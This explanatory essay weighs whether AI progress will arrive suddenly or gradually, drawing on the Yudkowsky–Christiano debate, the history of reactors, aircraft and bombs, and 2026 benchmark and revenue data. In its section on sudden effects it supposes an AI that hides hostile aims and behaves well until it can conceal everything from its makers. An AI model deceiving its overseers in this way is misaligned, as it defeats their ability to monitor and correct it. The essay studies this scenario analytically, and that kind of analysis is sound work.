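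In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book, uses the reactor as a lesson about safety margins. Fermi ran it at very low power and so avoided complications that occur in reactors powerful enough to be useful. The supplement describes a hypothetical, unknown effect that appears once the flow of neutrons has grown 16,000-fold and pushes k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anybody can react. Delayed neutrons stop holding the reaction back near 1.007, so at 1.02 the power would double about every twentieth of a second.

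The supplement's precedent is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The designers wrongly thought that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb was inert, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. In September 1944, the first large reactor at Hanford, Washington, shut itself down within a day or so of starting up because a fission product, xenon-135, was absorbing its neutrons. The physicists hadn't foreseen this effect either, though it lowered k. I think this is a better use of the reactor analogy than the original one, because it doesn't require AI to have a sharp threshold. It requires only that powerful systems behave in ways that weak ones don't, and that people have little time to respond.

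### The reactor is not the bomb

Grace pointed out in 2015 that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns only the start of the first reactor, when a single machine went from almost inert to self-sustaining. People who half remember the analogy tend to confuse this with the jump in explosive power from TNT to the atomic bomb. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, so a chain reaction can't explain why the bomb was so much stronger. The extra power came from the new energy source, and Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI.

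This reply means the bomb no longer supports the reactor argument, but it does not refute the argument itself. Whether a single AI could improve itself explosively is a separate question from whether AI as a technology will leap ahead of its trend. A bomb-like leap would require a new source of ability that is far richer than the ones researchers use now and has no intermediate versions.

Yudkowsky thinks AI may still be missing an essential ingredient. In 2021 he listed fission weapons among his examples of inventions that had depended on one, along with the Wrights' work on stability and their wind tunnel. Christiano called the bomb the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI. He noted that it took years and tens of billions of dollars in today's money, and that the country that built it accounted for roughly 35% of the world's munitions spending, by his estimate. A surprise on that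 scale would be unlikely to come from a small, unknown team.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano wanted to dismiss the bomb as well, since somebody could surely draw a graph of destruction per dollar that made it look ordinary. He had a point, because the first bombs do look ordinary by that measure, on the weak evidence available, but they were no less deadly to the people of Hiroshima.

### No airplane flew 80% slower

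Christiano argues in his essay that a slightly worse version of an important invention usually comes first, and that this earlier version is usually almost as useful. Yudkowsky answered that the Wrights had built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that "flew but 80% slower".

The Flyer needed an airspeed of about 30 miles an hour to fly. At 6 miles an hour, its wings would have produced 4% as much lift, or about 30 pounds, and the machine weighed 750 pounds with its pilot. An otherwise identical airplane that was one-fifth as fast could not have flown. This is good evidence that a long series of small improvements can end in a yes-or-no result.

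The Wright Flyer is much weaker evidence for a sudden effect on the world, because it could barely stay up. Christiano replied that the Wrights' machine had to become far better before it mattered, and that by then airplanes had an industry behind them. The example would support a sudden AI takeoff only if the first AI to cross the threshold were also powerful right away, which the Flyer was not.

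Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts found that most famous firsts were just as feeble. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin made too little to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Inventors trying to cross a threshold sacrifice other qualities to do it, as Alcock and Brown's team did when it converted a bomber mainly to carry fuel. Theodore Maiman built the first laser partly because his rivals were trying to build more practical ones.

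Korzekwa's other patterns are less reassuring. Progress tends to be fast after the first version, and often before it, and experts disagree about what will work until someone demonstrates it. If AI follows these patterns, a poor first system might be followed very quickly by a dangerous one. Korzekwa gave about a 50% chance that at least one of these patterns was mostly wrong, and he had drawn them largely from technologies that people had nominated as examples of jumps.

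The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the pattern of weak first versions. Korzekwa argued that the Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials. Without those pressures, its scientists would probably have tested a useless device first. A commenter disagreed, saying that the hardest part was getting enough fissile material. Either way, the bomb's builders had a strong reason to make the first one effective. A company that spends billions of dollars training a single model and deploys it immediately would have a similar reason, so the Wright brothers' experience is a questionable guide to AI. Korzekwa acknowledged that a multibillion-dollar government project might produce an AI that was dangerous in its first version.

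Yudkowsky also thinks the effects of AI could be sudden even if its abilities rise smoothly. Regulators may keep good but imperfect systems out of the economy, so most buyers may not get self-driving cars before something far more powerful arrives. An AI that wanted to act against its makers would also have a reason to wait. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would behave well, because the other 5% would give it away. Once it could hide everything, it might act, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behavior. Regulation has slowed other technologies, but the second case assumes an AI with hostile aims and the patience to conceal them, and we can't learn from the Flyer or the reactor whether such an AI is likely.

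### Crowded fields and overlooked ideas

Christiano has another reason not to expect AI to look like the Flyer. Few people tried to build airplanes in 1900 because there was little money in it. He believes that valuable technology usually takes a lot of work to make, and that the more valuable it is, the more people will already be working on it. In a crowded, well-funded field, somebody has usually found the easy gains already, so one team is unlikely to find a huge one. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI before anybody built a system capable of taking over.

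Yudkowsky answered that a field can be crowded in the wrong place. The Flyer and the first reactor were small, odd, peripheral projects compared with everything people spent on travel or weapons. A commenter on the exchange asked where a field ends. Hardly anyone was working on controlled airplanes in 1900, but plenty of people were working on flight, many of them with balloons and airships. The difficulty is that after a surprise, one can always say the winning approach had been an uncrowded field of its own.

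Christiano answered that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones but improve faster. In a large field, people notice this and invest before the new approach overtakes the old one. He gave the automobile as an example, since there were many bad cars before there were good ones.

The history of physics partly supports each of them. The copper-based superconductors of 1986 began with a modest temperature record, as Christiano would expect, but a very large one came only a year later, which left little time to notice. Several of the world's best laboratories spent four years looking at split uranium without recognizing it, because they all trusted the same theory. They weren't rich, but they were competing hard. Money and competition make it less likely that an idea will be overlooked, but they help least when everybody has the same reason for overlooking it.

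Hanson says the question is how lumpy innovation is. In the debate collected by Yudkowsky and Hanson, he thought the whole economy might come to double in months or less. But he doubted that one project would race ahead of everybody else, since most progress comes from many small innovations that spread from one group to another. If a year's progress is the sum of 10,000 independent improvements of about the same size, luck will make the total vary by only about 1%, but if it depends on four, the total will vary by about 50%, and a single team might stumble on most of the year's progress.

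Hanson later cited evidence from academic citations. In every field a few papers get far more citations than the rest, but the distribution is much the same across fields, so he saw no reason to think that ideas in AI were unusually lumpy. This check is useful but indirect, because citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, and a paper cited only slightly more than others can still contain the last piece that makes a machine work.

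### The chimpanzee example

Yudkowsky's favorite example of a sudden advance comes from evolution. In 2008 he wrote that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans build reactors. This suggested to him that general intelligence might be a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

Astral Codex Ten compares the history of AI with animal evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and not much changed. It roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, and the result was language, mathematics and spaceships. This second increase took around seven million of the 500 million years of animal evolution, which is proportional to about one year of AI's history since 1955.

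Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability, because chimpanzees had no particular use for science or technology. Large, easy gains could therefore go unrealized until the ability happened to become useful. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and would take such gains as soon as they could. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to an unusual company that forgot to have a sales department and saw its sales leap from almost nothing to millions when it finally set one up.

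This is a good explanation of why the human case might be misleading. It doesn't show that the easy gains in AI are all gone, since a company can pick up only the gains it knows about. Yudkowsky also answered that even if evolution wasn't looking for general intelligence, it found a small change that produced a lot of it, so such changes must exist. The two men disagree about whether AI developers will come across one all at once or in pieces, and the comparison with chimpanzees can't settle that.

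*The Problem*, a recent statement of the case for fast takeoff, relies less on evolution and more on AI itself. It says that in board games and in predicting protein shapes, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before it far surpassed them. Christiano had expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, so the two sides' predictions differ on at least this point.

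### Base rates against details

There are so many possible comparisons that people can easily choose one that gives the answer they want. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis", and imagines a player arguing that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. Using a base rate is meant to avoid this problem by counting a whole class of technologies instead of picking one.

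In the 2021 discussions Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, started from about a 5% chance of a jump that matters. He supposed that among twenty technologies, only nuclear weapons had such an immediate effect on the world. Sempere's survey, which found a big discontinuity in 24% of technologies, suggests a higher figure. Shah gave several reasons for going lower. Nobody could point to anything in AI like the new physics behind the bomb. The field was already sixty years old, so researchers had probably found many of the easy gains. And the prediction was for a jump at one particular point, near human ability, whereas Sempere's survey counts a technology if it jumped anywhere.

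Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to starting there. Physics, he wrote, "doesn't care" what people regard as a large impact. Suppose somebody in 1800 learned that new physics would one day make it possible to build a bomb that could level a city, and wondered whether it might also set fire to the atmosphere. They would need to know how the bomb works, and the history of ships and buildings would be almost no help. Bensinger argued that we should likewise estimate the effect of the first AI that can do science as well as people by thinking about what such reasoning can do. Specific knowledge of this kind matters more than the general pattern, just as a customer who knows she is in a bookstore can ignore the fact that most stores sell no books.

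Shah accepted that new physics would be a reason to move away from the base rate, but he saw no reason to think human-level AI would be different from existing AI on a larger scale. He also thought a pattern could be informative before anyone understood why it held. If discoveries in many fields rarely have large immediate effects, there is probably a reason, and it may apply to AI too.

Bensinger is right that good knowledge of a case should outweigh a base rate. The trouble is that his bookstore customer knows what kind of store she is in, and people who study AI don't agree on that. One can combine the two approaches by asking how far to trust a detailed theory. Suppose the theory gives a sudden jump an 80% chance, and that without it one would say 5%. Someone who thinks the theory has an even chance of being right should say

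$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 42.5\%$$

and someone who gives it one chance in ten should say 12.5%. Replacing 5% with Sempere's 24% raises these answers to 52% and about 30%. The base rate matters, then, but mostly to people who don't think much of the theory. In later comments Christiano put the chance of the kind of world Yudkowsky expects at 10% to 20%, so even the leading defender of gradual progress was well above Shah's starting point.

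### What Wilbur Wright and Fermi failed to foresee

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky also argued that people may get little warning of important inventions, which often look decades away even to those about to make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years off, and he flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi said a year later that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years away. Fermi achieved a chain reaction in 1942.

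The Wright story is true in outline, but there are two versions of it. Wilbur himself gave the figure as fifty years in a 1908 speech. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, another supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the figure as a thousand years, which goes back to Orville's recollections. Both versions date from years after the event and describe Wilbur on his way home from a miserable season of gliding. Within weeks he was giving his much more hopeful lecture in Chicago, and by the end of 1902, about a year before he succeeded, he was looking for an engine.

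Fermi's 90% comes from Leo Szilard's recollection of a conversation in early 1939. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Physicists had known about fission for only a few weeks and had not yet shown that it released neutrons. Fermi's estimate was pessimistic about a chain reaction but did not rule one out. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky himself suspects that Fermi made up the number and would have said one percent if he had known what Rabi would reply. If so, the number isn't very good evidence of what Fermi believed. The fifty-year remark is even weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky repeated it from memory and admitted in 2017 that he had not kept the source.

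Yudkowsky's argument is better than its examples. He says that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. Suppose experts always say "decades away" when that is true, and say it four times in five when the invention is two years off. Someone who began with even odds between the two should then put the chance of decades at only 56%. The remark is nearly worthless as a forecast, but it is not evidence that the invention is close, and many people were right when they said that flight was decades away.

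He also thinks experts judge the future by how hard the work is with their present tools. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark fits this. Rutherford was right about the proton beams of 1933, but he could not account for fission, which nobody had discovered yet.

The 2025 supplement also quotes the *New York Times*, which wrote in October 1903, just over two months before the Wrights flew, that a working flying machine might take from one million to ten million years. The passage is a joke about how long birds took to evolve, and its author knew nothing of what the Wrights were doing, but it does show that an outsider's confidence is poor evidence of how far away an invention is. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the stronger example of Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years. AI forecasters have had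 similar trouble. In 2021, users of the Metaculus website expected the first truly general AI in 2049, and two years later they expected it in 2033.

None of this shows whether performance will rise smoothly. An invention can surprise people because they weren't watching a steady trend, or because nobody had told them about it. People inside the nuclear project became less surprised as the work went on, and by the end they knew which layer would make the reactor critical. But the work was secret, and most of the world first heard of it after the bomb fell on Hiroshima.

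## AI progress so far: simultaneous discoveries, smooth trends and jumps

AI researchers have repeatedly made the same discoveries independently, as inventors did with calculus and the telephone. They have measured performance much more often than earlier inventors did, so we can check how smoothly AI has improved. Progress on broad measures has been fast but fairly steady, and the pace has increased since about 2024. Scores on some individual tests have risen from near zero to most of the available marks within a year.

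### Backpropagation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how to change each weight to reduce the network's errors.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input, 2, by a weight of 3, then multiplies the result, 6, by a weight of 4. The output is 24 but should be 20, so the squared error is 16. Backpropagation starts at the output, where the slope is 8, meaning that the squared error rises 8 times as fast as the output does. The second weight multiplies a 6, so its slope is 8 × 6 = 48. The slope for the middle result is 8 × 4 = 32, and the first weight multiplies a 2, so its slope is 32 × 2 = 64. Both weights have positive slopes, so lowering them a little reduces the error.

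Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, applied backward so that each stage reuses the slope from the stage after it. For a network with a million weights, it takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network, while testing the weights one at a time would take a million runs.

Researchers discovered backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, several times. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used similar backward calculations around 1960 to plan flight paths. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described a general version that works for any chain of computer calculations, but he didn't apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed the idea in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later applied it to neural networks. In the mid-1980s David Parker, Yann LeCun, and the team of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams worked it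 out again. Rumelhart's team made it famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*, which showed that networks trained this way form useful internal features.

Rumelhart's team credited Parker and LeCun with finding backpropagation independently. This is good evidence of a multiple discovery by Merton's test, which relies on researchers' own reports that somebody else made the same discovery. Kelley, Bryson and Linnainmaa also belong on the list if the invention is the backward calculation, but not if it is the use of that calculation to train networks. The long gap between their work and the neural network research also supports Brannigan and Wanner's view that multiples result from failures of communication, since the earlier work was in control engineering and numerical analysis, which few people studying neural networks read.

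### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic both proved it false.

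| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts on 372 other open problems |
| October 16 | A model at Anthropic finds the core of its algorithm |
| October 25 | Date on OpenAI's manuscript |
| October 26 | OpenAI announces its proof |
| October 27, 05:12 UTC | Anthropic's paper appears online |
| By October 28 | Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have posted simpler proofs |

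Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the October 16 date and describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. The model produced 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) without human input, and researchers then worked with it on the presentation. OpenAI announced its result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data". Anthropic released its paper after OpenAI, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

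If Anthropic's date is right, its model could not have copied the published proof, which came out ten days later. The case for independence is therefore good, though it relies partly on Anthropic's own account of its work. We can't tell which model was first, because the date on OpenAI's manuscript may not be the date of discovery.

The models probably shared much of their background, however, since AI companies train their models on much of the same published mathematics. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including one from 2024 in which Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski had already linked a conjecture about tensors (tables of numbers with several dimensions) to another about how hard searching must be. The two models were independent in roughly the way Newton and Leibniz were, in that they built on common earlier work but took the final steps separately. But running one model a thousand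 times would not produce a thousand independent discoverers, because every copy has the same training.

A case from the previous month is much less clear. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his progress with Levent Alpöge and his dealings with OpenAI. Their work built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Fortune (2026) called the story "complicated, controversial, and acrimonious". Because the two sides had been in contact, the timing alone isn't good evidence that they worked independently.

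The October 6 release also gives some idea of how many attempts failed, unlike the old lists of multiples. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If the 372 solved problems are under 10% of the total, it failed on more than 3,300 others. A list of only its successes would make these discoveries look much more inevitable than they were.

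### Chess, Go and image recognition

The Swedish Computer Chess Association has rated chess programs since 1984. It uses the Elo system, in which the gap D between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's share of the points:

$$\text{expected share} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. The best chess program's rating rose by roughly 50 points a year. Between 1984 and 2018, AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The most noticeable jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years. The well-known 1997 match, in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, mainly marked the point at which this long rise passed the best human player.

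AlexNet, the neural network that convinced many researchers to take up deep learning, also falls short of a ten-year jump. In the annual ImageNet competition, programs had to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut it to 16.4% in 2012. The earlier trend would have supplied 2.4 of those 9.4 points, so the jump was

$$\frac{9.4 - 2.4}{2.4} \approx 3 \text{ years}$$

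Two earlier data points are barely enough for a trend, but even if the true rate had been half as fast, the jump would still equal well under ten years of progress at that rate. AlexNet also built on advances that had accumulated over a long time. It used a kind of network that LeCun had developed in the 1980s, was trained with backpropagation on a collection of over a million labeled photographs, and ran on graphics chips made for video games.

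Go is a better case for people who expect jumps. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, contained little new technology but broke the trend in playing strength. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2016 that it had won 494 of 495 games against other programs. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 1,080 points, or more than twenty years of progress at the usual pace in chess. But Go programs had been improving faster than that since about 2006, so the lead was equivalent to fewer years of progress in Go.

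### Whether the pace has changed

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. Two research groups have tried to build measures that stay useful longer.

METR, which evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

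Going from 50 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes 3.3 doublings. Models would reach eight-hour tasks in about January 2027 at the older pace and about April 2026 at the newer one. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models were already completing software tasks that take a professional a full day, and that they were improving faster than the measurements could track. This fits the newer pace better. But once models can do nearly all the tasks in the test, the estimates depend on a few very long ones and become much less certain.

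Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines results from many tests into one capability index. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. Eleven months later, the record among models without a separate reasoning stage was only 126.5, but by September 2024 it had reached 132.7. Progress therefore seemed to stall for almost a year and then speed up sharply. However, the uncertainty is large, and GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from about 121 to 130.

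The acceleration is clearer over a longer period. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived during the faster period.

Costs have also been falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. This 750-fold drop is unusually fast, since the average rate would give about a 47-fold drop over eighteen months.

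The growth rate therefore seems to have changed, perhaps by a factor of about two, without any ten-year jump on these measures. But, as with artificial light, a ten-year jump has to be very large when progress is this fast. At one doubling every seven months, ten years is about 17 doublings, so the task length would have to jump from one hour to around 145,000 hours, or about seventy years of full-time work. A much smaller jump could still catch people unprepared.

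### Tests that leap

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments whose rules the player must work out without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points because the testers ran the same model in different ways, so part of a jump on such a test can come from the software around the model.

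The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

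A pass-or-fail score can jump like this while the underlying skill rises steadily. Suppose a project fails if the agent makes even one serious mistake, and that such mistakes happen independently. If the agent makes an average of λ serious mistakes per project, the chance of making none is e^(−λ), by the Poisson formula that Price used for multiple discoveries. Now suppose λ halves every six months.

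| Months | Average serious mistakes per project | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 4 | 2% |
| 12 | 2 | 14% |
| 18 | 1 | 37% |
| 24 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 30 | 0.25 | 78% |

The agent improves at a constant rate, but its score hardly moves for six months and then climbs from 2% to 61% in a year and a half.

On this model, the Remote Labor Index scores of 2.5%, 21% and 41.3% correspond to an average of 3.7, 1.6 and 0.9 serious mistakes per project. Mistakes fell about fourfold in a year, which is fast but much less surprising than a sixteenfold rise in the score. If ARC-AGI-3 worked the same way, going from 1% to 70.3% in eight months would require a thirteenfold fall in mistakes, so the scoring method explains less of that jump. Developers may also have improved faster at this kind of puzzle once they had a public test to aim at.

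The model can turn any two scores into a number of mistakes, so it shows only that steady progress could have produced the leap. Yudkowsky objected in the 2021 exchange that one can always find a continuous step in a process, but that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". A customer who needs a finished project can't use one with a serious mistake, even if the number of serious mistakes has fallen from four to one.

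Sometimes another measure shows progress that came before an apparent jump. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes two attempts to have Claude program a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of the tasks alone, but people using it were about twice as effective as people without it, and took 181 minutes to finish the set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one task in under ten minutes. Solo performance jumped between the two attempts, but Opus 4.1 had already shown some of the skill by helping people.

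### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger language models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. On tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, performance stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply.

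Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the sharp rise. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the improvement was smooth. More test questions showed that even the smaller models did better than chance. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

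This is strong evidence about the cases they examined, but the practical worry remains. Someone adding up a bill needs the exact total, and a smooth measure gives warning only if researchers know to track it beforehand. Some abilities also appear suddenly even under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text during training. On several tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction passed a certain level, even with scores that gave partial credit. The suddenness of many abilities therefore comes from the scoring, but a few look like real threshold effects.

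### A leap in theory only

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a much larger jump on one measure but no jump on another. Theorists rank algorithms for 3-SAT by the constant c in the running time 2^(cn). The lowest known value of c was about 0.69 in 1985, 0.42 in 1999 and 0.39 in 2019. The new algorithms reduce it to zero because their running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed positive c.

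A straight line from 1985 to 2019 falls by about 0.0091 a year. Extended to 2026, it would account for 0.06 of the final drop of 0.39, leaving a jump equal to about 36 years of progress at that rate. Measured from 1999, after the easier gains, the old pace was only 0.0014 a year, and the jump equals about 260 years of progress. The jump counts as a discontinuity on either baseline, but it is large only on the 1999 one.

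The practical effect is zero. OpenAI's main bound on the running time is roughly

$$2^{\,n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}}$$

leaving out constant factors. With logarithms to base 2 and 65,536 variables, log n is 16, its logarithm is 4 and its square root is also 4. The exponent is therefore still n, and nothing has been saved. With 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number not far short of the atoms in the observable universe, the exponent has only halved. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the constants in OpenAI's paper and found that the algorithm behind this bound simply tries every possibility for all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input that large.

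Computational Complexity adds that the result doesn't speed up other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Later algorithms may be more practical, but for now the case shows that an AI can overturn a central belief in a field without changing what anyone can compute.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

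In 2021 and 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for questions on which their views of AI progress would lead to different predictions. The clearest was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and about 8% that one would win a gold medal. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also gave about 8% for a similar achievement, and Yudkowsky gave 16% or more. In July 2025, in another near-simultaneous result, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

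Yudkowsky won. He had given the event a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. This is the "1 bit" of credit that Christiano had promised him. Christiano had also said that such a result might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

Neither model solved the hardest problem in 2025, which was the sixth. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but under Christiano's rules the third problem counted as the hardest that year, because it was about combinatorics and the sixth was about algebra, and AlphaProof did not solve the third.

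The medal suggests that AI progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it is weaker evidence that progress was discontinuous. Yudkowsky himself doubted that a win would count against gradual progress, since Christiano could reply that a much larger model had naturally done much better. A gold medal in 2025 also fits the faster of METR's two trends fairly well.

### Economic growth, revenue and investment

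Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, meaning that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected output to keep growing at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy is growing at roughly 3%, and the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate. These figures are consistent with both predictions. Faster growth could be strong evidence for Christiano's view, but ordinary growth can't show that he is wrong until it is too late.

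Revenue has been more informative. Christiano's view implies that AI should become a large business well before it can take over. Yudkowsky thought precursors might have little effect on the world, and in 2021 he gave GPT-3 as an example of a system that foreshadowed later ones without transforming society. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Professional-grade forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. This favors Christiano's view, although Yudkowsky had said his scenarios were only examples.

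Coding assistants are a large part of this business. When the two men debated, GitHub's Copilot had just been released as a preview, and it mostly completed lines of code. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. A useful and profitable assistant came before an AI that could replace a whole research team, as one would expect if progress is gradual.

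But recent growth rates are a poor guide to what comes next. 80,000 Hours puts the annualized growth rate of Anthropic's revenue at 8,400%, or 85-fold a year. At that rate, revenue of $100 billion would grow past world output, roughly $120 trillion, in about nineteen months. Growth will have to slow long before then unless the world economy changes radically.

Christiano also expected trillions of dollars of investment before any AI could take over. In early 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers. Two years at that pace would exceed a trillion. In 2021, when Yudkowsky imagined a company going "all in" on scaling up an AI, he used a figure of $100 million. Investment has reached the scale Christiano had in mind, but his prediction is about the order of events, and it can't be fully judged yet.

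Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, raised its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from about 62% in the year to January 2021 to 75% in the year to January 2025. This suggests that demand for chips grew faster than supply. The rise fits both Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff and Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden one, since investors can bid up the price of chips before either.

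### How much AI research AI does

The evidence most relevant to takeoff concerns AI's part in its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

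In November, OpenAI gave more detail in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Done without human help, March 2026 | Done without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle at a fixed success rate had therefore at least roughly doubled in seven months, consistent with METR's estimates. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

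The average also combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

Researchers find agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. When surveyed about a hypothetical trade, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures because research has many other bottlenecks.

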